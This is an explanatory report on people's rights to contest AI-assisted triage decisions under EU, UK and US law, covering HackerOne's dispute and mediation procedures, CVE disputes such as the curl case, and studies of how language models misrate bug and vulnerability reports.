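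Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a looser version in 2025, but according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states left that version out. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the wider package in May.

### Explanation first, oversight later

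The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. As worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them.

The Act's main right for individuals is the right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions made by an official with the system's help. But it doesn't require anyone to review or change the decision, and it applies only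 where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that the article's practical effect may therefore be limited.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or reverse an output. The power to override matters to claimants because an official without it can't correct the system's mistakes. But the article gives claimants no way to make an official look at their case.

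The two articles also start on different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, along with most other duties for Annex III systems, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards were late. It did not postpone Article 86, which keeps the general start date of August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date did not move. On the face of it, the right to an explanation began 16 months before the duty to make systems that people can oversee.

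Claimants may still struggle to get the explanation. Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, so an agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Systems already in use by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency with an old fraud model could rely on this for several more years. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also starts only in December 2027, so until then claimants may not know there is a system to ask about, even if they have a right to an explanation.

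The Act goes further than the GDPR on ranking. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until June 23, 2026 according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, give the example of a system that assesses and prioritises applications for income support when an agency is short of staff. The system counts as high-risk because it can influence the "timing or effective access" to the benefit. A system that flags claims for possible fraud also counts, even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. A tool that only chooses which official should handle a file is not high-risk. In the Commission's view, neither is a system that manages complaints about loan decisions, as long as it doesn't reassess the applicant's credit. A lender could therefore use AI to triage appeals against automated loan decisions without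 the triage system being high-risk.

### Rights for people who report posts

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, doesn't require people challenging a decision to show that it used personal data or affected them significantly. In a dispute over a post, it protects both the person who posted it and the person who objected to it.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons to the person who posted if it removes or demotes their post, suspends their payments or closes their account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. The service must state the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether it used automation, and how to seek redress. There are exceptions, such as for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

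The law covers demotion, which brings it close to ranking decisions, but only when the demotion is a sanction. The author of a post should get a statement of reasons if the platform demotes it for breaking a rule, but gets none if it ranks low because a recommendation system predicts that few people will click on it. The author sees the same fall in readers either way and has to trust the platform to say which happened.

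Article 20 requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after a decision. Someone who reported a post as illegal can use it to challenge a decision to leave the post up. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This limit doesn't apply to the first decision, so a platform can let AI reject a report that nobody has read, as long as a person helps decide any complaint that follows. The article doesn't specify how much that person must do.

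A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. The user can choose any body certified for that type of dispute, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. It charges users little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the fees. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, so the user may still have to go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from both the internal and outside procedures.

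### How much a human has to do

The GDPR's restriction on decisions made "solely" by automated means gives companies a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer suggests. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* tries to address this by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far profiling produced the result. The government can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. On March 31, 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on updated guidance.

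The same Act made it easier for companies to use automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since February 5, 2026, companies have not needed consent, a contract or legal authority for most solely automated decisions with significant effects, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

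Under the looser test for the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. This makes a large difference in an overloaded queue. If an analyst could have opened a low-ranked item but never did, the process included that opportunity, but it is hard to see any meaningful human involvement.

One of the rules for law enforcement would suit security triage. Police can withhold notice of an automated decision, and the right to contest it, for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person gets a human review without having to know about the decision. Software users aren't told about closed security reports either, but companies have no comparable duty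 to reread those reports on users' behalf.

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. People can't use it until it takes effect on January 1, 2027, or later if a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

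Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. This is wider than a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions, since a person may have made the final choice. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises the new duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Consumers who are refused a review will therefore have to persuade the attorney general to act.

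### Hearings for American benefits claimants

No general federal law in the US gives people a right to contest automated decisions. Benefits claimants have an older protection in the Constitution, which bars government from taking someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Recipients must get timely notice that states the reasons, and a chance to present their case and confront witnesses against them before an impartial decision-maker.

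In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing, because recipients could respond in writing beforehand and have the hearing afterwards. To decide which safeguards are required, courts now weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. For example, if a human check costs $100 per case and prevents two wrongful suspensions in every 100 cases, each prevented suspension costs $5,000. That may be worth paying for a family about to lose its rent money, but not for a short delay to a small supplement. The court didn't reduce the test to a formula like this, but an AI system's error rate is relevant evidence under it.

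Due process mainly protects benefits that people already receive. The Supreme Court has never held that it covers new applicants, though many lower courts have. Some statutes also protect applicants. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, must offer a hearing to anyone whose claim is denied or "not acted upon with reasonable promptness". People can therefore challenge a long wait even if nobody has decided their claim. Most people in overloaded queues don't have that right.

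Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", although an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also told agencies to notify people of adverse decisions. The current memorandum instructs agencies but gives claimants no right to sue. It also doesn't bind the states, which run much of the benefits system.

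### Four cases

Each law sets its own conditions, so two people harmed in similar ways can have very different rights. The table shows how the main conditions apply to four triage decisions, mostly under EU law.

| Decision | Personal data? | Serious effect on the person? | Does the person hear of it? | Legal right to human review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report closed as a duplicate | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Uncertain |
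| Security alert ranked low | Usually no decision about a person | None at the time | No | None |
| Complaint about a post, never read | Not needed | Not needed | Acknowledgement only | Only after the platform decides |
| Benefits claim flagged for checks | Yes | Yes, if payment stops | Often not at first | Usually once payment stops or the agency refuses |

The **benefits claim** has the best protection, but that protection often comes late. If a flag stops a payment automatically, the claimant has a good case that this is a solely automated decision with a serious effect. If the flag only sends the file to an investigator, the agency can reply that a person will decide. SCHUFA then helps the claimant only if investigators nearly always follow the flag. The claimant can challenge the eventual refusal, and in the US a suspension of existing payments, but the weeks of extra checking may pass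 without notice. At that stage, a right against delay, like Medicaid's, is more useful than a right to an explanation.

For the **complaint about a post**, the reporter has a decision to challenge if an AI system concludes that the post is legal and closes the report, and a human must take part in handling the challenge. If the system instead ranks the report so low that nobody reaches it, there is no decision to put through the complaint system. The law does require platforms to process reports of illegal content in a timely and diligent way, and the reporter can complain to the national regulator that the platform failed to do so. But complaining to a regulator is slow, which matters when the post is a threat made that morning. Someone who reported a breach of the platform's own rules, rather than illegal content, has an even weaker claim.

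The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may cover bug reports. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, and a researcher's report and the verdict on it look similar. The case for covering the researcher's reputation score seems stronger still, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's reliability or performance at work. It is harder to show that the decision affects the researcher seriously enough. Losing a $200 bounty hardly compares with being refused a mortgage, but a full-time bug hunter might show that wrong verdicts had cut their income or pushed their later reports down the queue. Even then, they would get a human to read the report, which HackerOne already provides if the researcher comments on a closed report.

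The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, might offer more. It covers self-employed people as well as employees. It entitles them to written reasons when a platform refuses payment for work, and to a reply within two weeks if they ask for a review. Legislators had drivers and couriers in mind, and the directive doesn't cover platforms that only connect clients with freelancers. HackerOne could argue that this is all it does, but a researcher could answer that the company also scores people, routes their work and judges the results.

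Otherwise the researcher has to rely on a private contract. Bounty rules commonly let the company decide whether a report is a duplicate, how severe the flaw is and what to pay, so a mistaken verdict may not breach the contract. Someone who reports a flaw to volunteers offering no bounty may not have a contract at all. In the EU, either kind of reporter can ask a national computer security response team to mediate with the software's maker, but the team can't overturn the verdict. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to fix vulnerabilities without delay. Regulators enforce that duty, which protects users but gives the reporter no right of appeal.

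The **security alert** falls outside every right to contest a decision. Suppose monitoring software flags an odd login to a customer database, and an AI system scores it too low for an analyst to see. The customers face the risk, but the system has made no decision about any of them, and nobody tells them about the login. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places cybersecurity monitoring of electricity networks outside the high-risk category. Even if it were high-risk, Article 86 would not help the customers, because it excludes critical infrastructure systems.

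A high score can create rights that a low one doesn't. If the system flags an employee for stealing data and automatically locks their account, the employee can argue that the decision used their personal data and perhaps that it seriously affected them. The law then lets them contest a false alarm. People left exposed because a real threat scored too low have to wait until the harm occurs. If a thief takes their data, the company must tell them when the risk to them is high, and they can sue for damages. The CJEU held in December 2023 that the company then has to prove its security measures were appropriate, which could force it to explain why nobody opened the alert.

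## How security queues let people dispute a decision

Researchers with no legal right to a review depend on whatever procedure the recipient of their report offers. HackerOne has one procedure for disputing closures by its AI agents and another for disagreements with the company that runs the bounty. The CVE Program, which coordinates the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, hears disputes over whether a flaw deserves an identifier and whether its record is accurate. NIST accepts requests to analyse records it has postponed because of its priorities.

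| Procedure | Who can file | Time limit for filing | Who reviews | Who can change the decision | What the filer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on an automatic closure (HackerOne) | The researcher | None stated | A person | HackerOne or the company | The closing comment |
| Mediation (HackerOne) | A researcher with a positive signal | Three months from closure | HackerOne's mediators | Usually the company | Replies to the request |
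| CVE dispute | Anyone | None in the operational rules | The body that issues the identifier, then those above it | The same bodies | The outcome, and an explanation on any disputed record |
| National Vulnerability Database request | Anyone | None | NIST | NIST | The record's status label |

### A comment that brings in a person

HackerOne expanded automatic closure between July and September 2026. According to Lee, it did so in stages, and only after the agents had proved more accurate than its existing baseline. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the report. The company that runs the bounty can also reopen any closed report.

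Appealing seems very easy. Lee mentions no form, deadline or standard of evidence, so a researcher should get a reader even by writing only "please check again", without a reason such as "this address does not require a login". This helps people who have found a real flaw but explained it badly. It also makes it possible to contest every closure automatically. HackerOne has some protection against this because it now verifies the identity of anyone who submits to a bounty program, and a person who loses a verified account can't easily open another.

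Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but gives no error rate for either. If analysts wrongly close three in every 100 such reports, an agent that matches them does too. The comparison also depends on how HackerOne finds mistakes. If it counted a closure as correct unless somebody objected, the agent would look more accurate whenever a researcher gave up instead of objecting. Lee credits some of the biggest gains in accuracy to researchers who spoke up about decisions, so their objections have already served as quality control.

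### Did a person approve the closure?

HackerOne's help pages make it hard to tell whether a person reviews every decision to close a report. *Agentic Signal Enrichment* says the software only makes recommendations, and a human reviewer accepts, edits or rejects each one. Its duplicate check never closes a report. But HackerOne's guide to the triage service describes an agent called Agentic Validation that can close a report as a duplicate without waiting for a person.

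The recommendations and the closing agent may be separate features. HackerOne offers the recommendations to some companies that don't buy its triage service, while the closing agent is part of that service. But triage customers get the recommendations too, and the web address of the page about them still contains the words "agentic validation". Neither page explains how the two are related. The safest reading is that the promise of human approval covers the recommendations and not the agent that closes reports.

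HackerOne also states that the agent does not override an analyst's judgement on whether a report is valid. That can be true even when the agent closes a report automatically, because no analyst has judged the report yet.

The account that posted the closing message can help a researcher tell whether a person approved the closure. If the account has the "BOT" label, the agent acted and a comment should bring in a person. If it belongs to a human analyst, an AI system may still have written the text, since the software drafts comments for reviewers to post. In that case a person has already approved the closure, and the rule Lee describes for automatic closures may not apply.

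HackerOne has another tool that could make some disputes easier to settle. For certain types of flaw, an agent opens the affected website in an isolated browser, follows the researcher's steps and takes screenshots. The flaw in the shop's order pages seems well suited to this, because it exposes sensitive data and needs no login. The agent could test the shop's claim that the address requires a login, and an engineer would only have to look at the screenshots.

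The agent currently tries to reproduce flaws only in reports that have passed the initial checks, so it never tests a report wrongly rejected at that stage. HackerOne could also run it on disputed closures. The agent returns "inconclusive" if reproducing the flaw requires a login, so a human would still need to test, for example, a flaw that lets one logged-in customer read another's orders.

### Mediation without a power to overrule

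A researcher who can't settle a disagreement with a company can ask HackerOne to mediate. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* lists two grounds for a request: the decision departs from broad industry standards, or the company has broken a published commitment. Examples of the second include paying less than the advertised minimum without explanation and removing a website from the program because of the researcher's report. A broken commitment is easier to prove because the researcher can cite what the company published.

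The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher opens the report, selects the type of dispute and explains it.
2. HackerOne emails the company's security team and asks it to try to resolve the matter within three business days.
3. If that fails, HackerOne looks at the report, the researcher and the company, and decides how far to escalate. Its customer staff may then press the company to reconsider.
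4. If the dispute continues, the mediation team contacts everyone involved and tries to reach an agreement.

All of these steps rely on persuasion, but HackerOne can also compensate researchers with its own money. If it concludes after an internal review that someone mishandled a report, it may choose to pay the researcher from its Make It Right Fund. The payment doesn't fix the software, so users remain exposed if the affected company still refuses to accept that the flaw is real.

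HackerOne is also not neutral, because companies pay it and its own analysts or agents may have made the disputed decision. Lee leads both the triage team and the mediation team. This may speed up corrections, because the mediators can go straight to the people who closed the report. But it also means that a researcher who thinks HackerOne's triage was careless has to complain to the department responsible for it.

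The conditions for mediation exclude some of the people most likely to need it, because only researchers whose signal is above zero can request it. Suppose a newcomer's first report describes a real flaw and HackerOne wrongly marks it "not applicable". The newcomer loses five points and has no accepted reports to offset them, so they can't use mediation to challenge the mistake. A newcomer whose first report gets the milder label "informative" can't request mediation either, because that label doesn't raise their signal above zero.

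HackerOne also refuses to mediate over a report that closed more than three months ago. That limit is reasonable for payment disputes but works badly for merged reports. If the company takes four months to fix the first flaw, the researcher can't prove that the second one remains until a month after the deadline, and then has to submit a new report.

HackerOne advises researchers who dispute a decision to mention similar reports that had different outcomes, if possible. Few can, because most reports are confidential. HackerOne's example of a good request argues that two reports marked as duplicates concern different addresses and attacks. The researcher may have seen only one of them, and HackerOne says it can no longer add outsiders to the original report, for security and privacy reasons.

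Companies may direct every dispute into this channel. In *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, GitLab tells its customer support staff not to offer a second review, but to send the researcher back to the discussion on the HackerOne report and mention mediation. Keeping disputes in one place stops people from trying one department after another and keeps details of unfixed flaws out of support tickets. But mediation begins with an email to GitLab's security team, so the dispute soon returns to the company.

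### Disputing a missing identifier

A CVE identifier is a warning to everyone who runs a program that they may need to update it. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to issue identifiers within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products, so the supplier is often the first to rule on whether its product is vulnerable.

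Roots supervise groups of numbering authorities, and top-level Roots are above them. The US non-profit MITRE is a top-level Root and also runs an "authority of last resort", which can issue an identifier when no other body will.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, let any party dispute a finding about a vulnerability, a decision on an identifier or the content of a record. This is much broader than HackerOne's rule. For example, a hospital that uses the affected software could file a dispute even if it didn't discover or report the flaw.

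The rules also require a Root to decide whether a flaw exists if the flaw is already public and the supplier's numbering authority refuses an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours. If the flaw does exist, the Root must have another authority issue the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A supplier therefore can't block a request by ignoring it, which is close to what Abiri asks for.

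If the supplier denies that the flaw exists, a researcher who has kept it secret has to start a formal dispute, which is a slower route. The difference gives a frustrated researcher a reason to publish early, which could put users at risk.

The CVE Program (2022) set out the original dispute procedure. The objector sent their reasons to the numbering authority, which had three business days to acknowledge them and normally another five to decide. An objector who lost could appeal to the Root and then to the top-level Root, each of which followed the same steps. After that, a Council of Roots could choose to take the case and give a final ruling.

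That last step was not fully in place. In its July 10 minutes, the CVE Board (2024) noted that the Council was not yet an official body and that the Board had never formally approved the policy. The CVE Program replaced the policy in July 2025. In *CVE Announce* (2025), it acknowledged that many people had found the process opaque, "often feeling like a 'black box'", and promised clearer procedures.

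### Four months for one bug in curl

A 2026 dispute shows how the newer procedure can work. A researcher found that curl sometimes accepted a security certificate for the wrong website. According to *a CVE dispute*, a daniel.haxx.se post giving the curl project's side, the error occurred only if the website's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. An attack would also have required several other unlikely conditions. The project fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, but refused to issue a CVE identifier.

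The researcher took the dispute to MITRE, which contacted curl on February 10, 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again on May 28 and June 15, and curl sent much the same answer each time. On June 24, MITRE ruled for curl and called the decision final. The dispute had lasted 134 days, although each level normally had eight business days under the 2022 policy.

The decision itself seems defensible. Curl has around thirty billion installations, and security teams around the world have to check and update them whenever an identifier is issued. The project argues that a warning about a practically impossible attack wastes those teams' time. Under the current rules, a numbering authority should issue an identifier if it can't reach a clear decision, but curl had no doubt about its decision.

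MITRE's explanation was thin, though. In its letter, MITRE quoted curl's reason, that the attack required a privileged local attacker, and said it agreed, but did not answer the researcher's arguments. Because curl had already fixed the bug, the four-month delay mattered only to people running older versions. The same delay would have been much more serious if the bug had not been fixed.

MITRE's account of its workload helps to explain such delays. When a supplier refuses to assign an identifier, MITRE's authority of last resort treats the dispute as an ordinary request, ranks it with all the others and gives it no extra resources. MITRE says that AI has made 2026 a difficult year, and it plans to use technology to help sort the claims it receives. If that technology also ranks disputes, a researcher's appeal against a low rank could itself be ranked low.

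The CVE Board discussed another dispute that ended differently. One numbering authority took up a researcher's claim against a supplier that was also a numbering authority, and the dispute ended when the authority that had brought it published a record. Researchers may have a better chance with a numbering authority's support than when they write to MITRE alone, but two cases are too few to tell.

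### Publishing the disagreement

When the people involved can't agree whether a published record describes a real vulnerability, the CVE Program can mark the record "disputed" and add an explanation, which its members must show wherever they display the record. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also issues identifiers, adds the objector's reasoning to its public entry.

This remedy lets users see both views and doesn't require the reviewer to know who is right. It is rarely used. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 numbered for 2025. It also leaves users to decide which side to believe. If 1,000 security teams each spend ten minutes on that decision, they spend about 167 hours in total. A reviewer who could settle the question in a week would save most of that time.

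The CVE Board has debated this choice. One suggestion was to have a group with several perspectives make final decisions, while other people saw more value in showing users both sides.

The tag helps a supplier that objects to a record more than a researcher who objects to the absence of one, because the objection has to be displayed on a record. The 2022 policy mentioned an exception, which it described as infrequent, in which the authority of last resort published a new record already marked as disputed. MITRE could have treated the curl bug that way if it had thought the question was close.

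### When two flaws need two identifiers

The CVE Program also has public rules on merging. Under the main test, two flaws should have different identifiers if they are "independently fixable".

If the two SQL injections in HackerOne's example were in a software package that many shops install, they should get two identifiers, because an engineer could repair either address without the other. Unlike Intigriti's test, this test of whether flaws can be repaired separately depends little on which repair the engineer chooses.

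Two flaws count as one vulnerability if one is possible only because of the other, as when an arithmetic error in a program makes a memory error possible. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share an identifier.

The rules also set defaults for cases of doubt. A numbering authority should issue a single identifier if it can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently, but separate identifiers if it can't tell whether two products share vulnerable code. The first default is riskier for users, because a mistaken merger can lead security teams to think one repair has fixed both flaws, while a mistaken split makes them read two records for one problem.

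Numbering authorities can correct either mistake later by splitting or merging identifiers, and can issue a new identifier if a repair turns out to be incomplete. Someone who objects to a merger can make a clear case by repairing one flaw and showing that the other attack still works. The objector can also read the published record, an advantage over a HackerOne researcher who can't see the report that theirs supposedly duplicates.

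### Asking for a second score

The National Vulnerability Database ranks records by rules, not by AI. The three groups it puts first include flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in critical software. People can email NIST to ask it to analyse another record, but NIST sets no deadline for answering.

Someone who sends such an email may be pointing out a mistake or asking for a favour. If NIST has overlooked that a product meets its published definition of critical software, the record should move up the queue. If the record really is outside the three groups, granting the request depends on spare capacity, which may be scarce.

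The same reform removed an automatic check on severity. NIST used to calculate its own score for every record, even if the numbering authority had already supplied one, but it no longer does so routinely. If a supplier rates a serious flaw in its own product as minor, NIST will therefore check that rating only if someone asks. Anyone can ask, but they first have to suspect that the score is wrong.

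### Disputing one answer at a time

A decision tree, such as SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), ranks flaws through a short series of questions instead of a single score. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA applied the approach to federal civilian agencies with *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive that bases the deadline for repairing a flaw on four questions. The last column of the table lists suggested evidence that could show an answer is wrong.

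| Question | Who answers | Evidence against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the affected system publicly exposed? | The agency that runs it | A successful connection from the open internet |
| Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities? | CISA | Traces of a real attack |
| Can an attacker automate every step? | CISA | A script that completes the attack unaided |
| Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | CISA | A demonstration of total control |

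The four questions have two possible answers each, which gives 16 combinations. CyberScoop reports that a flaw that meets all four criteria must be repaired within three days. Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, writes that agencies must follow the directive's SSVC-based timetable within 180 days, by December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

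CISA publishes its three answers for every CVE identifier. For CVE-2025-13034, a different flaw in curl, GCVE's record lists no exploitation, "no" for automation and "partial" for technical impact. A researcher who has written a script that carries out the whole attack can dispute the automation answer without disputing the other two.

A CVSS score can also be disputed one input at a time. The same record gives the curl flaw a score of 5.9, partly because it rates the attack as complex. If the attack were rated as simple, the score would be 7.5. Each path through the directive's tree leads to a deadline, but with a CVSS score the researcher would still need to find out what an organisation does with a 7.5.

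Published answers can also go out of date. CISA's entry for the curl flaw dates from January 8, 2026, a month before AI-written reports began to flood HackerOne. An AI agent working alone may now be able to carry out an attack that needed a skilled person then. CISA warns in the directive that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time defenders have to react, so an answer's age is a reason to check it again.

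A company that uses AI to rank reports could borrow this method. The model could answer a few fixed questions about a report instead of giving it 62 points out of 100, and the company could show the researcher the answers. The shop's researcher would see "login required: yes" and know what to dispute. But a tree with 16 paths puts many reports on the same path. If 30 reports reach the top category and staff can read 20, the company still needs a way to choose which 20, and the researchers need a way to challenge that choice.

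The question about exposure also shows why people outside an organisation struggle to challenge its internal rankings. An engineer who notices that a server listed as internal answers requests from the open internet can have the deadline for fixing its flaw shortened. The people whose records are on that server have more to lose, but to challenge the ranking they would have to know about the server, the flaw and the agency's answer about exposure.

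Security alerts are even harder to challenge because they have no public record. But a customer may notice and report an unfamiliar login to their account. That report works as an appeal if staff connect it with a low-ranked alert, but the alert keeps its low rank if the report goes into a separate customer service queue.

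## Tests of how AI models misjudge reports

HackerOne says its agents match or beat its analysts but gives no error rate, so evidence about how AI triage goes wrong has to come from tests. Researchers give a model reports that people have already judged, then compare its answers with the human judgments. The accuracy figure means little without a baseline, such as the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For appeals, the direction of the errors also matters, because it determines who has reason to complain.

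### Severity scores that run high

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source software. For each report, the researcher and the software's maintainers had agreed on the ratings behind the CVSS score. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, had to put each report in the right band: Low (below 4.0), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above).

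The best combination of model and prompt got 119 of the 240 reports right (49.58%). Always answering "Medium" would have got 94 right (39.17%). Training a small model on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so they treat that figure as an upper bound.

Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. The share underrated ranged from 7% to 48%, so at least one combination underrated reports about as often as it overrated them. When the prompt included a scored example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. This alone would be weak evidence of bias, because almost any wrong rating of a Low report is too high. But each model rated at most ten of the 240 reports Low, which suggests that they avoided that rating.

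To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on four reports. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The agreed score rated its confidentiality impact as none because it disclosed no data. Every model that produced a usable rating scored that impact as high. The reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 was that overwriting files could let an attacker run code and then read data. The models also tended to score the worst case when a report left something out. One plausible attack is enough to support a high score, but a low score requires that no worse attack exists, which a report rarely shows.

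Inflation changes the order of a queue only if it raises some scores more than others, since adding two points to every score would leave the order unchanged. The errors in these four reports suggest that inflation is uneven. A researcher who writes at length about what a flaw "could lead to" is likely to gain more from inflation than one who describes only what they saw.

### One flaw with five scores

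The study also tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a report about software that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. From the original report, Claude inferred that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and it scored the flaw 6.1. A rewrite stating that the reporter had not claimed a takeover lowered the score to 2.4. The researchers later used a model to reorganise the report, separating the effect the reporter had shown from the consequences they claimed, and Claude scored this version 4.2.

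| Source of the score | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Huntr | 8.1 | High |
| Claude, original report | 6.1 | Medium |
| Claude, reorganised report | 4.2 | Medium |
| National Vulnerability Database | 3.5 | Low |
| Claude, earlier rewrite | 2.4 | Low |

Compared with Huntr's score, 6.1 is too low and reorganising the report made the error worse, but compared with the National Vulnerability Database's score, 6.1 is too high and reorganising helped. A company that fixed only flaws rated High or Critical would fix this one under Huntr's score but under none of the others. The reporter could settle much of the argument by testing whether the new email address allows a password reset. An appeal should allow that kind of evidence, which better wording can't replace.

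The two published scores disagreed on three of the four reports in this experiment, so some of the "errors" in the main test may be reasonable answers. Researchers also take part in negotiating Huntr's scores, and they often stand to earn more from a higher one. If that inflates the agreed scores, the models overrate flaws by even more than they appear to in the test.

### Newer models and ordinary bugs

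Feng and colleagues doubt that stronger models would remove the problem, partly because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. That result is weak evidence about models from late 2026, which are far more capable than either.

*From Description to Score* (2025) tested GPT-5 and five other models on more than 31,000 short public descriptions of vulnerabilities, one property at a time. GPT-5 rated the effect on data integrity correctly in 78% of cases, against a baseline of 37%. It correctly judged whether an attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component in 77% of cases, against a baseline of 68%. It averaged about 79% across the properties, but a CVSS score combines eight of them. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only 15% of vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because a vague description tends to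 cause several errors at once.

*TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 75 bug reports from an open-source firmware project. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned the right priority to 67% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have scored 43%. With so few reports, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Adding examples from the project's old bug tracker cut GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy to 54%.

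Some models rate reports as less severe than they are. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on ordinary bug reports from the Eclipse software project. A version of Llama 3 trained for the task missed 64% of Critical reports, and Qwen 2.5 missed 31%. Most of the misses were off by one level. Staff could catch 95% of the Critical reports by reading everything that Llama rated "Major" or above, but with Eclipse's usual mix of reports, they would have to read about 74% of the queue. A company therefore has to measure whether its own system tends to rate reports too high or too low.

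### Real flaws among the rejected reports

A model can be too lenient overall and still reject many real flaws. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which companies had accepted 8,542. They asked GPT-5 to judge a test set of 1,989 as valid or invalid. GPT-5 was right 82.2% of the time, below the 86% it would have scored by calling every report valid.

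GPT-5 rejected only 27.5% of the invalid reports, about 77 out of 280. It also rejected 8.8% of the valid ones, which came to about 150 because there were far more of them. Two-thirds of the reports it rejected were therefore valid. That proportion depends on the share of reports that are invalid. In Microsoft's queue, the share with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42%. If 42% of reports were invalid, the same error rates would give about 115 correct rejections and 51 wrong ones per 1,000 reports.

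The reasons companies gave for rejecting reports help to explain the errors. Zheng and colleagues classified these reasons for reports of information disclosure, a common type of flaw. Some reports described a system that the bounty did not cover, or a fault in another company's software. Others described version numbers that were already public, dummy passwords, or behaviour that the company intended. A model can't reliably recognise these reasons from the report alone, and a researcher can't answer a rejection without knowing the company's reason for it.

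When the researchers gave GPT-5 similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, it caught 86% of the invalid reports of this type, up from 29%. Even then, about four in ten of the reports it rejected were valid. In one case, the added context was an earlier report of the same problem, which the new report cited. Someone who reports an unusual flaw would have no such precedent. When the researchers gave the model only the list of systems the bounty covered, it rejected 23% of valid reports instead of 13%.

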